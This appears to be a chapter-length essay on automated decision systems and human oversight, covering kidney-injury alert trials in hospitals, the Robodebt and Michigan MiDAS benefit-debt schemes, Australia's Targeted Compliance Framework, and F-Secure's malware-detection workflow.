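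Missed cases were much harder to deal with at X. The hospital expected about 200 blood tests a day, about 40 of which might show kidney injury. The person who read a result was often not the person who had ordered the test or taken the blood. If the algorithm missed Margaret, staff would get no prompt, so someone would have to know enough about her condition to suspect a kidney injury and notice that nobody had identified one. The huddles were supposed to help, but they worked better on some wards than others. Staff often struggled to find anyone with the time and expertise to lead them, since the huddles also had to cover falls, sepsis and other matters.

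A missing baseline caused similar trouble. Somebody had to ring Margaret's GP or another hospital for her old results, and at X nobody in particular was responsible for doing this. At Y, a specialist nurse could judge whether the search was worth the effort. If Margaret looked seriously ill, the nurse could get her urgent treatment without waiting for the baseline that the algorithm needed.

### Working for the algorithm

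Bailey and colleagues call such tasks *algorithmic work*, meaning work that people do mainly to keep an algorithm functioning, like searching for an old creatinine result so that the software can calculate a ratio. They contrast it with *care work*, which is directed at patients, like giving Margaret fluids because she is dehydrated. The two can overlap, since the old result may also help a doctor, but a nurse's time is limited and each takes time from the other.

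This is why they object to the phrase "decision support", which suggests that software presents information and a person then interprets it and decides. At Hospital X, they argue, the record sent the possible diagnosis around the hospital before anybody had judged it. People could only react to what the software had flagged or try to reconstruct what it had missed. Many of the required actions were ordering a test or passing a job to someone else, so staff could complete them all on time without doing much for the patient.

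In the worst case, an organisation focuses on responding to alerts and loses sight of care. Bailey and colleagues call such an organisation "dismembered", because it has separated tasks from human experience. They also worry about blame. The record timestamps every prompt, so managers can see when a nurse responded late, but it contains nothing about cases the algorithm missed. If Margaret died after a missed diagnosis, most of the available evidence would be about the staff.

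This is a useful warning about what a hospital can measure, but the study does not establish that patients fared worse at X. Bailey and colleagues chose to study the process, not outcomes, and they describe some of the key situations as hypothetical scenarios. Doctors also missed kidney injuries before the algorithm existed. X's system would make that problem worse only if staff took the lack of an alert to mean that the patient was fine, or spent so much time on prompts that they stopped looking. Either is plausible, but the article gives no count of missed cases.

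The hospitals may also have used different software, which would explain part of Y's advantage. The article says that both adopted the national algorithm, but later says that Y developed its own, which aimed to eliminate missed cases by accepting more false alarms. Y's nurses made the extra false alarms tolerable, but two nurses can check only a limited number of results. At X's expected volume of 40 possible cases a day, spending 15 minutes on each would take ten hours a day, seven days a week.

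### Alerts on their own

In the first randomised trial of these alerts, at the University of Pennsylvania, the system paged a doctor and a pharmacist about 1,201 patients and sent no page about another 1,192. According to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, the alerts did not change how staff managed the condition, and patients did no better.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial at six American hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The researchers randomly assigned 6,030 adults with kidney injury to an alert group or to usual care. For patients in the alert group, a pop-up with a link to suggested tests appeared whenever someone authorised to order treatment opened the record. Once a doctor had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the system hid the pop-up from that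 doctor for 48 hours. In the usual-care group, the system recorded when an alert would have appeared but displayed nothing.

The main outcome was whether, within 14 days, the injury reached a higher stage or the patient received dialysis or died. At least one of these happened to 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Doctors did notice the alerts, ordering intravenous fluids for 38.4% of the alert group and 34.8% of the others, and recording the diagnosis for 70% and 63%. They asked for a kidney specialist's opinion equally often in both groups.

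Almost all the alerts were correct. Laboratory errors led the system to enrol only 11 people who did not have a kidney injury. In the earlier algebra of review, accepting a correct output was assumed to give the right decision, but here a doctor could accept the diagnosis and still have no very effective way to act on it, because AKI has no specific treatment. Doctors treat the underlying cause, manage the patient's fluids and stop harmful drugs. They may often have been doing so already, since nearly two-thirds of the usual-care patients had the diagnosis on their record without any alert.

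Deaths within 14 days showed a more worrying pattern when the researchers separated the teaching hospitals from the others.

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

In the non-teaching hospitals, patients with alerts were 1.82 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72). The slightly lower death rate with alerts in the teaching hospitals could easily be due to chance. An outside safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial, but it looked at all the hospitals together, and the overall death rates with and without alerts were almost identical.

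### Could the extra deaths be chance?

Wilson and colleagues think chance is unlikely to explain the extra deaths. The p-value for the gap at those two hospitals was 0.003. The death rate in the usual-care group there was not unusually low, because it matched the rate from two years before the trial. Before the researchers switched on alerts at the sites where the harm appeared, they had already planned to test for differences between hospitals.

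But they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, and a search through all of them would sometimes turn up an alarming pair by luck. Multiplying 0.003 by 15 gives 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. This correction is crude. It is probably too harsh, since teaching status is a natural way to divide hospitals, but it also ignores the fact that death was only one of several outcomes that could have looked alarming. Adjusting for patients' characteristics also reduced the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58, which suggests that the alert group at these hospitals was somewhat sicker from the start.

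The subgroup had 765 patients (13% of the trial), of whom 92 died. Even if the harm was real, data from two hospitals cannot show that their non-teaching status caused it, because they may have had something else in common. Wilson and colleagues say the same and treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

The researchers looked for a mechanism. Alerts led to more intravenous fluids, which can be dangerous in excess, but this did not appear to account for the deaths. Drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts on the screen did not appear to explain them either. With so few deaths, these checks could have missed a modest effect. The remaining possible explanations are that alerts distracted staff from more urgent problems, that larger hospitals had safeguards against mistakes such as wrong doses, or that doctors felt they had to act,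 perhaps because they feared a lawsuit if they ignored a warning.

None of this has firm support. It is reasonable to conclude that a correct alert made no difference overall and may have done harm in some places. The possible harm matters because the trial's ethics boards had let researchers enrol patients without consent, on the assumption that an informational alert carried minimal risk.

More specific alerts have done somewhat better. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) studied alerts for patients who had a kidney injury and were taking a drug that could worsen it. According to *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022), doctors stopped significantly more of these drugs, and outcomes improved in one subgroup of the more than 5,000 patients. A subgroup benefit deserves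 as much caution as a subgroup harm, but these alerts do at least give doctors something specific to do.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. They found no link between alerts and lower mortality, but where hospitals used alerts, injuries were less likely to get worse and patients received more dialysis. The increase in dialysis could mean that doctors recognised more people who needed it or that they treated some people unnecessarily.

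### Alerts with training and a care bundle

If an alert fails because nobody knows how to respond, a hospital can try to improve the response as well. *An Organisational Level Programme of Intervention for Acute Kidney Injury*, by Selby, Casula and colleagues, describes how five British hospitals did this in the Tackling AKI study. The hospitals introduced electronic alerts, a care bundle and a teaching programme for staff. Laboratory staff also telephoned the wards about stage 2 and 3 results, so the alert did not depend on somebody happening to open a file.

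The study used a *stepped-wedge* design. All five hospitals began with usual care, and one more introduced the programme every three months, in random order. Researchers could compare each hospital before and after the change while allowing for trends that affected all of them. The design also avoided a weakness of the Yale trial, in which the same doctors treated patients with and without alerts and could have applied what they learned from one group to the other.

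Across 24,059 episodes, the programme did not reduce deaths within 30 days (odds ratio 1.04, confidence interval 0.91 to 1.21). But among patients who survived to leave hospital, the median stay was 0.7 days shorter, and longer stays were up to 1.3 days shorter. Kidney injuries also ended sooner.

An audit of 1,048 patients found that staff gave better basic care, although they often left the bundle unused.

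| Care that patients received | Before the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recognised the kidney injury | 69.4% | 88.8% |
| Fluid assessment | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| Medication review | 60.1% | 71.3% |
| Urine test | 37.4% | 64.7% |
| Use of the care bundle | 0% | 40.2% |

The shorter stays are encouraging but uncertain. Selby and colleagues did not adjust for the number of outcomes they tested, and they analysed the duration of the injuries only after seeing the result for length of stay. Recorded cases also rose by 12%, probably because staff tested more people. If the additional patients had been mildly ill, they would have lowered the average stay without anyone recovering faster. This is less likely because the increase was about the same at every stage of severity.

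The programme may have failed to save lives because better basic care cannot prevent most of these deaths, or because too few patients received the full bundle. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the alerts, since the hospitals introduced them together with the training and the bundle.

A Chinese trial suggests that the lack of a response to alerts may not fully explain why they fail to help patients. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined an alert with a care bundle in a trial of 2,208 adults who developed a kidney injury in hospital. Doctors diagnosed the condition more often and intervened more, but kidney function and other outcomes did not improve. Complete care is difficult to deliver even in intensive care, where patients get the closest attention.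 *Implementation of the kidney protection strategy in critically ill patients* reports that only 31% of 258 patients in European intensive care units received all the recommended measures.

### Advice from specialists

Kidney injuries have many causes, so one checklist can't suit every patient. Margaret might need fluids because she is dehydrated, but fluids could harm a patient with heart failure. The next Yale trial therefore put a "kidney action team" of a doctor and a pharmacist between the alert and the ward, a little like the nurses at Hospital Y. The team sent recommendations for each patient through the electronic record. According to Healio's *Kidney care recommendations, not alerts, increased best practices for hospitalized adults* (2024), the trial ran in two American health systems from October 2021 to February 2024.

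The trial enrolled 4,003 patients at seven hospitals. The injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 19.8% of cases with the team's advice and 18.4% with usual care. Chance could explain the difference, but there was no sign of a benefit.

Ward doctors carried out 34% of the recommendations they received, and 24% of the equivalent steps in usual care, where they received no recommendations, according to MedPath's *Can a Kidney Action Team Improve Patient Outcomes*. The advice therefore changed what happened to about one recommendation in ten. If following all of the advice would have cut bad outcomes by five percentage points, a very large effect, then raising the share followed by ten points might cut them by half a point, far too little for a trial of this size to detect. The result is strong evidence against the service as the hospitals ran it, but weaker evidence against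 the advice.

In some of the most recent research, specialists see patients before a kidney injury happens. At the University of Chicago, a machine-learning model estimated which patients were at risk of a severe kidney injury. Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, randomly assigned 180 high-risk patients to an automatic visit from a kidney specialist or to usual care, in which a specialist came only if the patient's own doctors asked. ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* reports that the specialist examined patients in person and reviewed, for example, their fluids and drug doses.

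The early visits did not reduce the peak rise in creatinine. Ward doctors were also less likely to follow the specialist's recommendations after an automatic visit than after one they had requested. Doctors who ask for help already think there is a problem, so they have more reason to act on the advice than doctors who receive it unrequested about a patient whose kidneys still look healthy. The patients whose doctors asked for help may also have been sicker, and so in more obvious need of the treatment. A trial with 180 patients at one hospital could miss a modest benefit, but the difference in how doctors treated the advice suggests that a better prediction alone would not have been enough.

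English laboratories still run the national algorithm. The UK Renal Registry reports that the share of people who died within 30 days of an episode of kidney injury fell from 18.8% in 2022 to 16.6% in 2024. The alerts may have contributed, but recorded episodes have also been rising, and if more of them are mild, the death rate will fall even if care does not improve. Among patients admitted as emergencies, the 2024 rate ranged from 15.9% to 27.4% across hospitals. Laboratories send the registry only their alerts, creatinine results and basic facts about each patient, so it cannot tell whether anyone on the ward read an alert or what they did next.

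## Automated debt and fraud notices in Australia and Michigan

Governments in Australia and Michigan built systems to accuse people of having taken too much in benefits, and the accusation became a debt unless the person could disprove it. The debt took effect by default, whereas a kidney alert changes nothing until somebody on the ward acts on it.

The Australian scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2020 and ended with the government promising to refund 470,000 debts to 373,000 people. Michigan's system accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Both governments wrongly assumed that a person's earnings over a long period had come in evenly.

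### Spreading a year's wages over 26 fortnights

Australians on benefits tell Centrelink, the national welfare service, what they earn each fortnight, and the law bases their payment on that fortnight's income. Employers report wages to the tax office as yearly totals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the two sets of figures. The software divided a person's annual wages by 26 and compared this average with what they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, the department demanded the money back.

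In a simplified example, Daniel earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses his job and claims benefit for the other 13, honestly reporting that he earns nothing. His wages for the year come to A$26,000, so averaging credits him with A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he had no work. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. The software then calculates that he was overpaid A$450 (half of A$900) in each fortnight on benefit, or A$5,850 in all, although he owes nothing.

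Kate, a second hypothetical claimant, receives the same benefit all year while hiding a job that pays A$1,000 a fortnight. She really has been overpaid, by A$450 a fortnight or A$11,700 over the year. But the tax office holds the same annual income figure for her as for Daniel, A$26,000, so no formula can distinguish their cases using that figure alone. Somebody has to find out what each of them earned in particular fortnights.

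Averaging works for people whose wages are steady all year, but many people on benefits have irregular work. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, an academic who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, points out that averaging is a particular problem for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Someone who finishes a course in December and starts a full-time job in January has half a year of study and half a year of wages in the same tax year.

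The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. In 2014 its analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand. The figure comes from a summary of the inquiry's report that the Attorney-General's Department wrote and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. Some of the differences may have been small, but a method that was wrong this often needed someone to check its results.

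### Who had to prove the debt

For years, Centrelink staff had used tax data only as a starting point. When the computer found a mismatch, an employee checked the records and contacted the recipient or the employer. Staff seldom used averaging, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed to it and other information suggested that the result would be reliable. For example, if Daniel had said his wages were the same every fortnight, dividing by 26 would have been reasonable.

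This took time, and the department managed about 20,000 such reviews a year. It planned about 783,000 for 2016–17, according to a 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. That was 39 times as many, too many to do by ringing employers. From July 2015 staff applied averaging on a much larger scale, and a year later the department put the process online and removed staff from it almost entirely.

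Recipients now had to establish what had happened. A letter would ask Daniel to go online and confirm his earnings, which might be from as far back as 2010. To correct them, he needed old payslips or bank statements. Unlike Centrelink, he had no legal power to demand wage records from his employer, which might have closed. The first letters left out the phone number of the compliance helpline. If he rang Centrelink anyway, staff had instructions to send him back to the website.

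If he did not reply, the department used the average. It then took the debt out of his benefits or passed it to a debt collector working on commission. People can have many innocent reasons for not answering a letter, and the department knew that many did not reply. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to its attempts to contact them, far more than it had assumed in its budget. Officials drafted a brief about the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from going to her.

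Counting silence as an admission also made the scheme look more accurate than it was. The department announced that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and the press called the other 20% an error rate. The department objected that a letter was only a request for information. Neither figure measured accuracy, because the 20% included people who explained the mismatch and owed nothing, and the 80% included people who never replied, as Daniel would have done if he never opened the envelope.

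### What the departments did with the warnings

In Australia, people repeatedly identified the fault behind the errors, unlike in the Allegheny County child-protection case, where staff corrected individual errors but nobody found the underlying fault.

Legal advisers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, were the first to object. In November 2014 they said that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. There is no evidence that Human Services saw this advice at the time, but Social Services passed on the objection in January 2015. A manager at Human Services then removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from a draft brief for the minister. Cabinet's budget committee received the proposal that March, with a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", and approved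 it.

Front-line staff saw the problem next. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, realised that the new process could not gather the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The inquiry found that the head failed to engage with what she had said.

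By then the public was complaining too. The ministers' side responded partly through the media, singling out some recipients who had spoken up. The government also made some improvements, including clearer letters, a better website and a manual step before the system could average anyone's income. It suspended averaging in some cases where letters went unanswered between February and August 2017. But it kept the method and used it in between 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

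Recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, could win. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that average income was not enough evidence of a debt, and told the department to recalculate using fortnightly salary records. A departmental lawyer found no grounds for appeal. The department followed the ruling in that case but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions of this kind, so the next person to appeal had no way of knowing about the ruling. Carney published his argument in an academic article in 2018.

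The Ombudsman had the best chance of stopping the scheme. In early 2017 his office asked whether it was lawful. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a new, more favourable opinion and explained the contradiction by falsely claiming that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme. The Ombudsman's report that April criticised the planning and the letters, but it relied heavily on an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme met legal requirements. For the next two years the departments cited the Ombudsman to defend the scheme.

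Officials also disregarded outside advice. The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report in 2017 when the head of Human Services decided she did not want it delivered. In August 2018 a private law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that would have created serious problems for the scheme. The department paid the invoice but never asked for a final version.

Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton applied in February 2019, and within days Human Services had recalculated her debt. Deanna Amato followed in June. The inquiry concluded that the government tried to avoid a ruling in both cases. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaging did not comply with the law. The opinion reached the minister five weeks later. In November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts based on averaging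 alone, and the court found the scheme unlawful before the end of the year, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

A new government set up that Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, in August 2022. The inquiry reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. In March 2026, the anti-corruption commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services officials during the drafting of the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison, of corruption. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because key admissions would not be admissible in a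 criminal court.

### Why the scheme lasted

Robodebt appeared to be working financially. By the end of 2018, Human Services was reporting about A$865 million in savings from its income-matching measures. But a Senate committee had found that some people paid debts they did not believe they owed, because challenging them was too difficult or stressful. Those payments counted towards the savings, so errors contributed to the figures that managers used to justify continuing the scheme.

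Most of the harm fell on others. Recipients bore the stress, free legal centres took on the cases, and call-centre workers dealt with people they had no authority to help. The department's risk plan for the online system listed only one risk, a shortage of resources. The government's plan to balance the budget also included savings from the scheme, so a manager who questioned the scheme had to explain where else the money would come from.

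Organisational researchers call what often happens next *escalation of commitment*, which means putting more into a failing course of action because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. The research goes back to the psychologist Barry Staw, and it fits the events of January 2017 well. The minister responsible, Alan Tudge, had praised the system in public, and when the complaints came he said, "The system is working and we will continue with that system." Improving the letters let him respond to critics without abandoning the calculation.

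The theory doesn't explain everything, because it describes people who misjudge bad news. The Royal Commission found that several officials understood the bad news and hid it. Others avoided learning it, for instance by leaving legal advice in draft or not asking for any. Better information about its error rate will not much help an organisation whose officials hide or avoid bad news.

The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. After it cancelled the unlawful debts, the scheme had saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to build, run and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million.

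### Was it an algorithmic error?

Robodebt can be seen as an unlawful policy rather than a software failure. The software divided by 26 correctly, but officials chose to treat the average as proof. A clerk with a calculator would have given Daniel the same false debt, and in the scheme's first year clerks did more or less that. On this view, testing the code would have achieved nothing, and blaming a faulty algorithm distracts from the people who were responsible.

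Most of this is right, and it is the best account of where the errors came from. But the system existed to recover money that people actually owed, so Daniel's A$5,850 was a wrong output even though the program followed its instructions. The program was also irreflexive in a simple sense, because it had no way to account for the possibility that he had been out of work for half the year.

More importantly, the policy alone would have done far less damage. Automation let the department plan for hundreds of thousands of cases a year, and it removed the employee who might have rung Daniel's old boss. The Royal Commission called automation, with the human element removed, "a key factor in the harm". I would only add a qualification — 

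putting people back did little by itself. After 2017 an employee had to take a step before the system averaged anyone's income, and averaging still went into more than half of the debts. The old process had protected people like Daniel because staff looked for evidence about particular fortnights.

Some people with unlawful debts had been overpaid, perhaps by roughly the amount on the notice. The government refunded their debts too, because an income average could not prove that they owed the money. The 470,000 refunded debts are therefore not a count of people who owed nothing.

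### How Michigan's computer found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, it decided many fraud cases without human involvement, including some dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

American employers report wages quarterly, and the agency often spread the total evenly across the weeks of the quarter. Suppose a cook earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports $6,500. Dividing that by 13 attributes $500 to every week, including the eight for which she truthfully reported no earnings.

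Robodebt and MiDAS both issued claims that people owed money, but MiDAS also issued findings that they had lied, even though an overpayment can result from an honest mistake by the claimant or the agency. According to a federal appeals court in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), the system sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information, and found them guilty of fraud if they did not answer within ten days. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so if the cook had received $300 a week for eight weeks, the agency could demand the $2,400 back and fine her another $9,600.

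Many people did not find out in time to object. In 2016 the state auditor concluded that the agency had failed to give proper notice to people it accused in 2014, according to *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017). Of the fraud penalties from the MiDAS period, 4,955 were resolved on appeal and 62,784 were never appealed, so judging the agency's accuracy by the number of appeals would have made it look better than it was.

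### What the agency's review found

Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, and others pressed the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to review its findings. The agency started with 22,427 cases that the computer had decided and found that 93% were wrong, according to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database. That figure, which is still quoted, covers only the first batch. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for all unappealed penalties.

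| How the agency reached its finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, and began refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, it lacked evidence. Reviewers reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. The 85% is therefore best read as the share of fraud findings that the agency could not support when it checked.

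### Why investigators left so many errors

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that human involvement helped, but the two groups may have differed from the start. The computer referred some cases to investigators and settled others itself, rather than assigning them at random, and the referred cases may have had stronger evidence of fraud. The agency also defined the groups differently at different times. In May 2017 it counted about 28,000 cases as having "some level of staff involvement", but by August the group of referred cases had 22,589.

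The review also covered only people whom the agency had penalised, so flags that investigators dismissed do not appear in the table. This makes it hard to tell how good the investigators were at catching errors. If they had received 1,000 flags with the same error rate as the computer's own findings, 850 would have been wrong. If they had then upheld all 150 correct flags, they would also have had to uphold about 118 wrong ones for 44% of their findings to be wrong. They would have caught 732 of the 850 errors, or 86%, yet nearly half of the people they penalised would still have been wrongly accused, because so many of the original flags were wrong.

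At the other extreme, the investigators may have dismissed almost nothing and merely received better cases. The published figures fit either story.

The evidence is better on why staff missed the errors that remained. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had been involved. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter to show that somebody had worked in a particular week, a method the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15%, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the file already contained new information that had arrived after the decision.

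Most of these mistakes came from a rule that both the investigators and the computer used. An employee who looked up the cook's record would have seen $6,500 for the quarter, done the same division and reached the same conclusion, that she had been working. Call screeners in Allegheny County could catch wrong scores because they had the original records and an account of the phone call. To catch a mistake, a Michigan investigator had to obtain the claimant's weekly wages or talk to the claimant.

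The agency said that in August 2015 it stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. But the following spring, John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, which represented claimants, said the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases" (Michigan Public, 2016). If an employee confirms whatever the screen shows, the agency and its critics can both believe their descriptions of the process are correct.

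### Settlements and reforms

Michigan's claimants waited nearly nine years for compensation. According to the University of Michigan (2024), the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, and about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused. MiDAS stayed in service, and *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (Bridge Michigan, 2021) describes continuing complaints about it during the pandemic.

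In 2020, the Australian government agreed to a class action settlement worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Reform has gone faster in some areas than in others. The anti-corruption body reports that the government has carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies deal with the Ombudsman. For automated decisions, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed a single legal framework. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. A narrower change takes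 effect on 10 December 2026, when privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies any use of computer programs for decisions that significantly affect people.

Publishing the rules would probably have helped with Robodebt. Income averaging is easy to understand, and Whiteford saw the flaw in 2017. He recalled thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. An auditor would have helped only if it had the power to see the legal advice and act on it, because the Ombudsman had asked the right question and received a false answer.

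### Cancelled benefits under the Targeted Compliance Framework

While the Royal Commission was hearing evidence about Robodebt, another Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, was unlawfully stopping people's benefits. This largely automated system penalises job seekers who miss appointments or do not apply for enough jobs. Repeated failures put a person in a "penalty zone", where the first further failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

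Until April 2022, an official who decided that somebody had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse had to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed the law to give officials a choice. An official might now find that a woman had no good excuse for missing an appointment, but decide that four weeks without money would be too harsh because she had a child to feed. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled payments automatically after the finding. People still investigated the excuses, but nobody decided whether the penalty was appropriate, as the law now required.

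The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that this had affected 964 people by July 2024, when the employment department paused the cancellations. Another 45 people lost payments automatically after the pause, under a different section of the law. The department had written the amendment without properly consulting its own operational teams or Services Australia, the agency that ran the payments. Quality checks at both organisations missed the error. Perhaps the checks tested only whether the software followed its specification, not whether the specification still followed the law. Once staff found the problem, it took a long time to stop the cancellations. The department had also not set up the framework of digital protections for job seekers that the 2022 Act required.

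The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) followed in December. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. By the start of that month the department had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, and 604 had received about A$873,000 in total, or roughly A$1,450 each. The Ombudsman judged the process unfair. People who wanted to claim more had to find old information about their circumstances, although the department had made the mistake. Robodebt recipients had faced much the same task in finding payslips.

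The compensation figures do not show how many cancellations were wrong on their merits. An official free to decide would have upheld some of them, but nobody can now say which, because nobody considered the merits of each case at the time.

The Ombudsman also criticised the automatic suspension of payments in the penalty zone, which stops the money before the person can explain, and recommended giving people five days to respond first. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). It has since undertaken, in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, to remove automated decisions where the law requires a person to decide.

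The 964 may be a small part of the total. The Ombudsman is also aware of concerns about cancellations under other provisions, and his report cites a September 2025 Guardian article which said that more than 300,000 people had had their payments illegally cancelled.

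## Malware detection at F-Secure

Malware is software written to do harm, such as programs that steal passwords or lock a company's files until the company pays a ransom. Anti-virus programs try to recognise and stop it, usually without asking anybody first, so this is decision automation. The Finnish security company F-Secure automated nearly all of these decisions. It assumed that its software was always getting something wrong and employed people to find the errors, whereas the departments behind Robodebt ignored repeated warnings about their method.

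Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen describe how this worked in *Flexibility vs. Structure* (2015) and a longer article, *High Reliability in Digital Organizing* (2019). F-Secure had about 950 employees at the time. According to the testing organisation AV-Comparatives, it split off its business products into a separate company, WithSecure, in March 2022. The studies therefore describe a larger organisation than today's F-Secure.

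### Too many files to check by hand

Customers' computers sent F-Secure an average of a million samples (suspicious files and other data) a day. At five minutes per sample, reviewing them all would have taken more than 10,000 analysts working eight hours a day. The 2015 study also gives a lower figure of about 200,000 samples a day, which would still have required about 2,000 people, twice the company's entire staff.

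People would also have been too slow. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including machines at 61 British health trusts and hospitals. Ten years before the first study, F-Secure's staff processed most samples themselves. By 2015, software handled every sample first and passed only a small share to people.

### From a suspicious file to a new rule

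Suppose Priya follows a link in an email and downloads what looks like an invoice. F-Secure's program on her laptop checks the web address against a list of dangerous ones. The address is new, so the program lets the download through. It then compares the file with "fingerprints" of known malware and finds no match. When Priya opens the file, it tries to download more data, as most malware does. A third check, which monitors how programs behave, detects this and stops it.

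The laptop reported the incident to F-Secure's servers, where a rule engine grouped similar samples, matched them with known malware families and gave most of them a verdict automatically. The remaining samples went to a response team, which worked in three eight-hour shifts from Kuala Lumpur. Analysts passed cases they could not solve to senior experts in the same office, and then to experts in Helsinki.

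F-Secure escalated problems to give people more time, whereas organisations often escalate to get a faster decision. Front-line analysts had promised customers quick answers, within 30 minutes for a critical case, so they passed anything they could not solve in an hour or two to the response team's experts. If the experts were still stuck after a few more hours, a separate research unit took over.

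Once somebody understood Priya's invoice, they wrote a rule to detect it. Customers' computers downloaded revised rules several times a day, so the fingerprint check could stop the same file the next time it appeared. F-Secure's analysts put each correction into the software, whereas hotline staff in Allegheny County could correct one family's score without repairing the fault that caused it. One F-Secure analyst said that the response team did not need to learn from an escalated case, because the problem would not come back. This is efficient but could leave front-line staff less able to cope when a rule fails.

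### Strict and lenient settings

F-Secure could block a safe file or website (a *false positive*) or let through a harmful one (a *false negative*). Stricter rules produce more false positives and fewer false negatives.

The company chose between them case by case. It could not fully check banking sites and search engines, because their contents change constantly. But customers needed these sites, so the company did not block them and relied on the other checks to catch anything harmful.

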